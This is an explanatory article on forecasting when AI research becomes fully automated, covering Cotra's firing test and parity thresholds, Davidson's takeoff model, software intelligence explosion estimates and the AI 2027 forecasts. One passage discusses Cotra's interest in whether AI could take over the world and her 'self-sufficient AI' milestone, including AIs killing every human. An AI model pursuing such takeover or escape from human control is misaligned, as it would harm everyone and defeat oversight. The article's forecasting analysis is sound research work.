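# Full automation of AI research and development as the key milestone for forecasting

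## What the milestone means and how Cotra came to it

AI forecasting is the attempt to put dates and probabilities on future advances in artificial intelligence. Forecasters disagree about which event to forecast as well as when it will come. One common choice is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at almost all mental work. Another is the moment when AI transforms the economy. Many forecasters now choose the point when AI can carry on AI research and development without people, a narrower event that they expect to come first. AI research, for short, covers the engineering, experiments and choice of directions that a company uses to make better models.

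Ajeya Cotra has done much to define this milestone. She worked on AI forecasts at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is now at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), she wrote that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She avoids the term AGI because people use it loosely. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she recalled a panel in New York where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten speakers expected it by 2030, but eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she pressed some of them, they fell back on a much milder idea of AGI.

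### From brain-sized models to automated research

The first milestone Cotra tried to forecast was economic. In 2020 she circulated a long draft report on transformative AI (TAI), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined TAI as software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. To make that measurable, she set the threshold at economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that an economy that now doubles every 25 years would double every two and a half.

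Cotra estimated when such a system might arrive by estimating how much computation its training would take. She began with estimates of the computation a human brain performs and assumed a model of about that size. She then used scaling laws, measured regularities linking a model's size to the amount of data it needs, to estimate the length of the training. The result depended heavily on what she called the effective horizon length, roughly how long a model must work on a task before it gets a useful signal about how well it did. Each training example requires running the model for that long, so the total computation rises in proportion as the horizon grows from a second to hours.

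She combined this requirement with three trends: better algorithms lower it, hardware gives more computation per dollar, and developers spend more on their largest training runs. For each year, the model gives the probability that spending multiplied by computation per dollar has reached the requirement. Nobody knew which comparison with biology was right, so she divided her probability among several. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* reports that she reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

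According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cotra's best-guess model gave about a 46% chance that the necessary computation would be attainable by 2050, and her overall median for transformative AI was also 2050. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, thought her method was the best available for a best guess, though he argued that it was useful for bounding the date, not pinpointing it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether and expected AI sooner.

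In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2036. Her first reason was that she had lowered the threshold. She had been picturing a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the tasks in machine learning research and engineering, if this made AI progress many times faster. For example, if human researchers were ten years from building an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. This calculation holds only if progress is limited by researchers' labour rather than by computing power for experiments.

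The lower bar changed two inputs to her forecasting model. One field should be easier to automate than all fields, so a smaller AI model might be enough. She also shortened the effective horizon, because AI development seemed to her unusually easy to learn from short tasks. A lot of code is available, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, whereas published biology papers leave out most of the thinking behind the experiments. The lower bar does not account for the whole ten years, however. Among other corrections, she found that her figure for computation per dollar in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low.

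In a 2023 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described a gradual path to the milestone. Each generation of models could take on more of the work of building the next, so progress might speed up well before full automation. Researchers were already handing small jobs to GPT-4, and she knew of one who put off coding for six hours while ChatGPT was down. She referred readers to her colleague Tom Davidson's model for how fast this feedback loop might run. She thought the older picture of an "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, was too all-or-nothing. In that picture, people do all the research until they build a machine that surpasses them at everything, and then the machine takes over the research.

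### The firing test

By January 2026, Cotra had a definition precise enough to bet on. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI research would count as fully automated if the AI company in the lead on 31 December 2026 could fire all its members of technical staff and its rate of technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She gave this a 10% chance of being true by that date. When she wrote this, she thought such a firing would more or less halt progress.

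The test is useful because it concerns the pace of the whole company. Nobody has to list research tasks and decide which of them AI can do, and people may remain better at some of them. The baseline is the company's current pace, including any help from AI. A company that had doubled its speed with AI and then lost a fifth of that speed by firing everyone would still move at 1.6 times its original rate. But the test is hypothetical, since no company is likely to run it, and Cotra calls the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary". She also wrote "(near) full automation", and she pictures people still involved in daily work at that point. They set broad goals, such as finding optimisation algorithms that learn from less data, and thousands of AI agents run the experiments.

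Her other January forecasts show why she cares about this event. She gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the top human expert in every domain by the end of 2026, most likely through the automation of AI research in the middle of the year. By March she thought some of her January forecasts had been too cautious. Her median forecast had been that by December the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. She wondered whether agents that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size by splitting them up. She thought this probably wouldn't work entirely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough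 might itself be a two-month task.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

The 25% threshold is one point on a long scale. In April, Cotra named three others, which apply to any sector of the economy.

A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone can first make some progress, however slow. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing all the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Farming has not reached even adequacy. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied yields, and output would probably fall by well over 90% without them, but it would fall by 100% if no human could do any farm work, because the machines would stand idle. Chess has already reached supremacy. A human can still draw against a computer by deferring to a machine teammate on every move, but anyone who wants the most wins per dollar will leave the human out.

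A hypothetical AI company illustrates how the thresholds relate. Its researchers make 10 units of progress a year without modern AI. The other quantities change as the AIs improve.

| Stage | People and AIs together | People alone | AIs alone | Change if the people go | Change if the AIs go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 20 | 10 | 0 | −100% | −50% |
| Adequacy | 25 | 10 | 1 | −96% | −60% |
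| Parity | 40 | 10 | 12 | −70% | −75% |
| Firing test passed | 100 | 10 | 80 | −20% | −90% |
| Supremacy | 200 | 10 | 210 | +5% | −95% |

In the parity row the two losses add up to 145%. People alone make 10 units and AIs alone make 12, so the other 18 of the 40 units exist only because the two work together. Those 18 are lost whichever side leaves, so both losses include them. In general, if people and AIs make T together, people make H alone and AIs make A alone, then the loss without people is 1 − A/T, the loss without AIs is 1 − H/T, and their sum is 2 − (A + H)/T. The sum equals 100% only when T = A + H, meaning neither side makes the other more productive.

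In the same notation, adequacy means A > 0, parity means A > H, passing the firing test means A > 0.75T, and supremacy means A > T. Cotra places her firing test somewhat beyond parity, which follows if the company would lose at least a quarter of its pace without AI. If it would lose less, it could in principle pass the firing test without having reached parity.

In April 2026, Cotra thought that AI had probably not yet reached adequacy at AI research. She expected that if AI agents replaced all the human researchers, the agents would get "catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. She was not sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing very bad code might push the field forward a little over years. She also thought nobody would notice when this became possible, because no company would hand its research to AIs that were barely up to it. She expected adequacy within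 a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

### Why AI research, and what it leaves out

Cotra singles out two sectors, AI research and AI production, because she thinks they will set the pace for all the rest. AI production includes chips, chip factories, the makers of their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI systems. The full version of the April post in Planned Obsolescence explains that at parity in research, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. AIs developed during the resulting acceleration could probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make semiconductors, from far less data than today's AIs need. Automating production would then mainly require deploying those AIs and manufacturing enough machines for them to control.

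Much of the argument depends on this last step, which is a prediction about AIs that do not exist yet. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that automated AI research is only one of the feedback loops needed for AIs to make more AIs, since the software runs on chips, which come from a long chain of factories and raw materials.

Cotra prefers a different milestone for some purposes. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that her professional interest is in whether AI systems could take over the world, and she proposed self-sufficient AI as the milestone for that question. By this she meant AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making more copies of themselves if every human died. AIs that killed everyone before reaching this point would bring about their own end too. She thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than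 not within ten.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks that is far too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he gave a less than 10% chance that AI would stop needing humans within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never would. His median was 50 years. He said that Starship's small delivery robots worked well when he saw them six years earlier and needed no great breakthrough, yet they were still not everywhere. Humanoid robots, he said, lack the touch and precision of a human hand, and they would have to be cheap to repair and last for years. He also doubted that AIs would have the unwritten knowledge of the people who keep chip factories running.

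Cotra answered that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, and that companies have good reason to train AIs in the factory skills that limit chip production. Lee had said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, so the forty-year gap between their medians mostly reflects disagreement about hardware, repair and scale. Someone could accept Cotra's date for automated AI research and still agree with Lee about the physical economy.

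### Who else forecasts it, and how far the target moves the date

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a stricter version of the milestone, in which firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), he gave this full automation about a 26% chance by the end of 2028, up from around 15% a short time before. He gave 30% to parity, which he defined more sharply than Cotra had, as the point where the company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. He had seen agents complete software projects that would take a person months, as long as the results were easy to check. He did not go higher because the agents had poor judgement about which ideas to pursue, and he saw that improving much more slowly.

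Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a bolder forecast in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026. He gave about a 60% chance that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without help by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. He argued that most AI research is patient engineering, that AI already does much of it well, and that even uncreative systems could therefore improve themselves, though more slowly than inventive ones. An AI that builds its successor very slowly could meet Clark's definition but not Cotra's or Greenblatt's, so part of the gap between 60% and 26% comes from the different definitions.

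These estimates were soon out of date. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026), Cotra concluded that new measurements at Anthropic pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Within days, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a related milestone, an AI researcher better than the best humans, would probably arrive in 2027.

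The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives very different dates for a much broader event. It reports an April and May survey of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The event requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the experts' numbers give only about a 40% chance by 2050.

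Greenblatt reports Cotra's spring median for parity in AI research as early 2030, and his own was early 2031. The choice of target seems to explain little of the gap of nearly twenty years, because the same two forecasters dated harder events only a few years later. Cotra's median for parity in AI production was mid 2032. Greenblatt's for a similar milestone, which also covered the ability to win wars, was late 2034. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said AI that beats the top human expert at any remote task, a higher standard of ability than the panel's, would probably arrive in the early 2030s.

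So most of the gap probably comes from differences between the forecasters. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and its experts have underestimated AI progress at least once. In late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A miss on one benchmark is little evidence about when AI will do every desk job, which also depends on cost and on many rare, awkward tasks. Still, the panel's 2050 forecast is weak evidence against an early date for automated AI research, which this question did not cover.

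## Davidson's model and the dispute over whether automated research speeds itself up

AI research is a small part of the economy. In a 2023 post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson put annual spending at about $20 billion on AI software research and $100 billion on hardware research. The world economy then produced about $100 trillion a year. Spending has grown since, but even if automation made the same work free, it would save only a small share of the world's income. Automating AI research matters more because it gives better AI, which can do more AI research, whereas the cheaper shoes from an automated shoe factory don't help anyone build a better factory. People who study this loop disagree about whether it would raise the pace of progress once or keep raising it.

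### The 2023 takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defined the length of takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the change within a year if they made it a priority, and that there are enough chips to run the AIs. This definition therefore depends on what AI could do, whether or not businesses have adopted it.

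The central quantity is effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that gets twice as much out of each operation is worth as much as twice as many chips. For the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

From biological anchors Davidson kept the idea that some amount of computation would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms. His median was 10^36 operations. He made two large changes. Cotra's model had algorithms and hardware improving at steady rates, whereas Davidson made both depend on how much research goes into them. He also let AI do part of that research before it reached human level. The simulation repeats four steps:

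1. It multiplies the three factors to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts that figure into the share of cognitive tasks AI can do. In Davidson's best guess, 10^32 operations give 20% and 10^36 give 100%.
3. It assigns AIs to those tasks, which raises economic output and the amount of hardware and software research.
4. Companies spend more on training, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so effective compute rises faster in the next round.

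The third step needs a rule for how much automation helps. If AI takes over half the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it. If the AIs also do twice as much of their half, total output doubles. More AIs would raise output further, but the half that still needs people would limit the gain, and Davidson guessed that the total could not exceed eightfold. In general, if AI does a share x of the tasks, his best guess is that output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late in the process, since the gain is between 1.25 and about 2 at 20% automation and between 4 and 64 at 75%.

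Davidson's best guess was that human-level AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of tasks. In his simulation, getting from the 20% level to human level took about 12 years without help from AI and about five with it. When he let the inputs vary across their plausible ranges, the median time was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs giving less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5. The median for tasks within AI research was longer, at 4.3 years, because AI would probably reach 20% of research tasks earlier, when it was speeding up progress less.

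The size of the gap affects the result most, but the evidence for it is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which would make it nearly 100,000-fold. Comparing the brain sizes and abilities of people and chimpanzees suggested a gap of only about 100-fold. He thought anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold was plausible.

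A lower training requirement for human-level AI also makes a fast takeoff more likely, because the gap must be smaller and companies can cross more of it by using a larger share of the world's chips. In Davidson's post, lowering the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 operations raised his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year from about 25% to about 40%. The model also put human-level AI in 2043, ten years earlier than biological anchors did with the same training requirements. Both dates are much later than Cotra's recent forecasts, but the feedback loop does not depend on them.

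### When better software pays for itself

In the 2023 model, progress depends on money and new chips as well as ideas. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson considered the narrower possibility that AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. They called this a software intelligence explosion. It could be fast because a company can start using new software almost at once, while new chip factories take years to build.

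The argument depends on r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research doubles. With an r of 0.5, research has to double twice for efficiency to double once.

Now suppose AIs do all the research, and that twice the efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. For efficiency to double, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it. The time it takes changes by a factor of

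2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

This factor is below 1 when r is above 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the next two go as follows.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 months | 8.5 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.0 months |

At r = 2 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 20 months. Physical limits on what a chip can do make that impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1. How far software could improve before then is uncertain.

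Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that r is hard to measure partly because frequent data on software research are rare. Davidson's 2023 model had a similar figure of 1.25, based on what he called a shaky estimate of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI research, using the number of people publishing papers as a measure of labour. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the areas extended down to about 0.7 and 0.4, well below 1. They thought the existing data and models were too weak to settle the matter and called for experiments.

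In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worked out what those estimates would mean. If r stayed at the estimated level and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster than it is now after about 17 months of full automation. Davidson is a co-author, so this is not an independent check on his view.

That figure relies on averaged estimates that imply doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster. This is surprising because researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, and r stayed the same, the calculation would give about 23 months.

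Davidson and Tom Houlden made a broader forecast in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

### A faster pace without an explosion

Automation could speed up AI research a lot even if r is below 1. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues divided the first figure by the second to estimate a new workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that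 expert-level AIs would cost no more to run than today's models.

Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson now works, has published a calculator for this case. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson credits Ryan Greenblatt with the point that progress would speed up even without an explosion. The calculator assumes that compute keeps growing at a constant rate. After automation, that growth adds and improves AI researchers faster than companies can add human researchers today.

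Better software also adds researchers. Suppose r is 0.6, counting only the contribution of researchers' labour. A 1% improvement in software then leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5%. Each round is smaller than the last, so progress settles at a faster pace and does not keep accelerating. With Davidson's quick guesses for the inputs, software progress becomes 3.3 times faster. If software accounts for half of AI progress and compute for the rest, overall AI progress becomes about 2.1 times faster.

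This gain depends on the stock of chips continuing to grow. If the stock were fixed and r were below 1, progress would slow after the initial jump. The gain at full automation would also be smaller than a comparison with an all-human company suggests, because earlier AIs would already have made some of the easier discoveries.

### Whether researchers can do without more chips

The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that testing ideas requires chips. A million AI researchers may achieve little if most of them are waiting for computing time. Davidson's 2023 model allowed for this bottleneck, but his estimate of its severity was largely a guess.

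Economists describe the problem with a number called the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute, for example because careful researchers choose better experiments. When it is below 1, the amount of compute limits how much extra labour can help.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. The more the companies shifted towards compute in response, the more easily the two must substitute for each other. They estimated the number at about 2.6, which leaves an explosion possible as long as r is above 1.

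They then tried measuring compute by how many experiments near the size of the largest training run a company can afford, since useful experiments may have to grow as models do. This gave an estimate of −0.1. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require new ideas to become so much easier to find as software improved that human researchers alone could set one off. Whitfill and Wu thought that fairly implausible.

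Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the pessimistic estimate could be badly wrong. The optimistic estimate assumes that the total amount of compute is the right measure. If it were, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed the result, but doing so reversed it.

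One reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. AI developers already use scaling laws to extrapolate from small tests. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind does not change whether an intelligence explosion happens. For small tests to change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from them.

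Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, give a different reply. They imagine an AI company with fewer researchers and much less time than today's companies, but the same total compute. For example, a company with 52 times as many chips could do a year's worth of computation in one week. They argue that anyone who expects the rushed company to make much less progress than today's companies should expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

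The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second half does not follow from it. In a simple case, labour and compute have equal weight, compute is fixed, and today's research effort is set to 1.

| Labour compared with today | Research effort, elasticity 0.5 | Research effort, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Same | 1 | 1 |
| Ten times | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit |

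At an elasticity of 0.5, losing nine tenths of its labour would cripple the company, yet unlimited labour would only double its research effort. The harm from losing researchers therefore does not show that adding more would help much. The thought experiment is still evidence against the view that labour hardly matters even now. The table covers only the quantity of labour, so it leaves out the possibility that AIs with better judgement than any human researcher could get more out of each experiment.

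### Scale, skill and time

Growth in compute may also have inflated the historical estimates of r. Some algorithms, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only when there is a lot of training compute. Because research effort and compute grew together, some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. If so, r would be lower than those estimates on a fixed stock of chips.

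Chan and colleagues described this problem and gave reasons why r might be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made to a model after its main training run and to the tools it uses. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, but even very many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

While some tasks still need people, it also matters whether a company gets more automated researchers or better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as interdependent, so strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in another. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI on the tasks AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If only efficiency improved, human staff would eventually hold the company back. A company that could pass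 Cotra's firing test would have no essential human tasks left, so this limit affects how soon the milestone arrives more than what follows it.

Training time and data would also remain limits after the milestone. The largest training runs can take three months or more, which is as long as the third doubling takes in the example with r = 2. Companies can keep improving a model after its main run, but nobody knows how far that can replace new runs. Data may run short because the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace after 2028. AI research can get new data more easily than most fields because AIs can test a change to their own software and learn from the result, whereas in biology they might have to wait for slower and more expensive experiments.

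### Broad automation as the main event

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the focus on research is a mistake. In *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI in March 2025, they argued that research explains only a modest part of past economic growth, and that much of the rest came from giving workers more equipment and from what firms learned by doing. Ordinary work is also a far larger part of the economy than research, so automating it should be worth more. They also thought that research takes many skills besides abstract reasoning, so AI able to do all of it could already do much of the world's other work. They expected AI to change the economy gradually and visibly, without a sudden leap inside one company. That spring they left Epoch AI to found Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu. The company builds simulated workplaces for training AI, so they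 have a commercial stake in broad automation.

Their case is stronger on where the economic value lies than on what will happen first. Much scientific research needs laboratories and physical skill, but AI research happens mostly on computers. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because success is often easy to measure and AI companies know their own workflows best. Davidson added in his post that a company might use its best model for its own research before selling it widely. He also expected adoption to take much longer than the three-year takeoff. He thought businesses would need about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided it was safe to use.

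Erdil and Barnett could still be right about the pace because of compute. If AI researchers cannot make progress without many more chips, AI companies will have to pay for those chips, and much of the money will have to come from customers who use AI for ordinary work.

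## The superhuman coder in AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

In Davidson's takeoff model, AI gradually takes over tasks of every kind. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, instead put the automation of coding first. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the coding at a leading company in early 2027, and superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental work, follows by the end of the year.

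Coding is a convenient place to start a forecast because computers can check much of it automatically, which lets researchers measure how well AI does it. By April 2025, METR had found a trend in AI's coding performance that forecasters could extend, but nobody had a comparable record of AI choosing good research directions. Coding also takes up much of the working time in AI research, so automating it should speed up progress before AI can do the rest of the work.

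*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that would let a company run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each agent must finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The tasks include implementing experiments in any researcher's specialty, but not coming up with experiments or deciding which to run.

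A supplement to *AI 2027* on takeoff describes the milestones after the superhuman coder. It gives guesses for how long human researchers alone would take to get from each milestone to the next. It defines the progress multiplier as the speed of algorithmic progress with AI help divided by the speed without it.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only research to the next milestone | Date in the scenario |
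|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best people at all AI research | 25 | 19 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best people at AI research | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | December 2027 |

If the multiplier rises smoothly from 5 to 25 over the first step, four years of research take about five months. The next 19 years take less than four months, and the last 95 take about two. Nobody had measured anything like these multipliers, so AI 2027's estimate of the takeoff speed is based mostly on judgement.

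### Two ways to date the superhuman coder

The first method extends the trend in METR's time horizons. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then tests AI models on them. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. The best model of early 2025 had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every 3.5 months since 2024, and Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

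Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how long the horizon had to become. Jurkovic's central guess was 1.5 months, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, that is about 73 months, so the horizon would reach ten years in April 2031. Lifland thought it equally likely that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, in which case the 16 doublings would take 37 months. The simulation drew its inputs from wide ranges. It also allowed time to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and assumed that progress would speed up as AI began to help with research.

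The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks with objective scores. A curve fitted to past scores suggested that AI would match the best people on these tasks in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months closing each gap would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland's central estimates included 18 months to handle longer tasks, six to work without tests supplied by others, and three to cope with large, complex codebases. His seven estimates total about 42 months, compared with about 75 for those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that also took part.

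| Median date for the superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The scenario is named for the year its authors considered most likely, which was earlier than their medians. Forecasts like these have a long tail of late dates, so 2027 can be the most likely single year even when more than half of the probability falls after it. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved later, to 2028, during the writing. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

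### The objections to the curve and to the multiplier

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the physicist and blogger titotal criticized the forecasting models, including the curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028 wherever it starts. If the best AI of early 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, the ten-year horizon would arrive 27 months later with a constant doubling time, but only about four months later with shrinking doublings. The forecast with shrinking doublings therefore makes little use of data on how good AI is today. titotal also argued that many other curves fit METR's short record, and that the final simulation used the forecasters' own ranges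 instead of the fitted RE-Bench curve.

Lifland and Jurkovic had reasons for the shape of the curve. The recent trend was faster than the long-term one, and for people the step from one-month to two-month projects seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, though they admitted they were unsure whether this carries over to AI. Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025 after earlier feedback, which moved his medians to 2029 and 2030. In December the authors added a note saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and disclosed a bug that had made one model's median about nine months too early.

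Lifland's better defence is that he had never fully trusted the models. His overall median was 2030 from the start, because he allowed for mistakes he had not found. This defends his forecast but also supports titotal's view that the simulations added little to the forecasters' own judgement. Later measurements have supported the 4.5-month doubling time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current figure at 4 to 4.5 months. The measurements don't settle whether the doublings will keep getting shorter.

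The time horizon may also be a poor guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared it with data on the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Horizons from the *AI 2027* trend were more than 110 times longer than either company's figure. Naam also found that the gap was growing, which makes it harder for forecasters to correct for than a constant one.

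Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, raises doubts about the multiplier of 5. If coding takes up a share p of research and AI makes it s times faster, research as a whole becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Even instantaneous coding would make research only 1/(1 − p) times faster, the low end of Davidson's range. A fivefold gain therefore requires coding to be at least 80% of the work, which seems high when researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

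AI 2027 did allow for bottlenecks. Thirty times as many agents, each working 30 times faster, could do at least 900 times as much coding as the human engineers, but the multiplier is only 5. Lifland and Jurkovic also expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research judgement of a median researcher at a leading company, although the definition doesn't require it, so people would not have to do all the remaining work. The law also takes the mix of work as fixed, whereas a company with almost free code could run more small tests and catch more bugs before an expensive run. These replies make a fivefold gain possible, but they rely on AI doing more than writing code. The objection is therefore strongest against the idea that automated coding alone would be enough.

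### Automated Coder and the comparison with Cotra's thresholds

At the end of 2025 the group replaced its simulations with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts a weaker milestone called Automated Coder. This is the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition applies Cotra's parity to coding alone and doesn't require a particular number of agents or speed.

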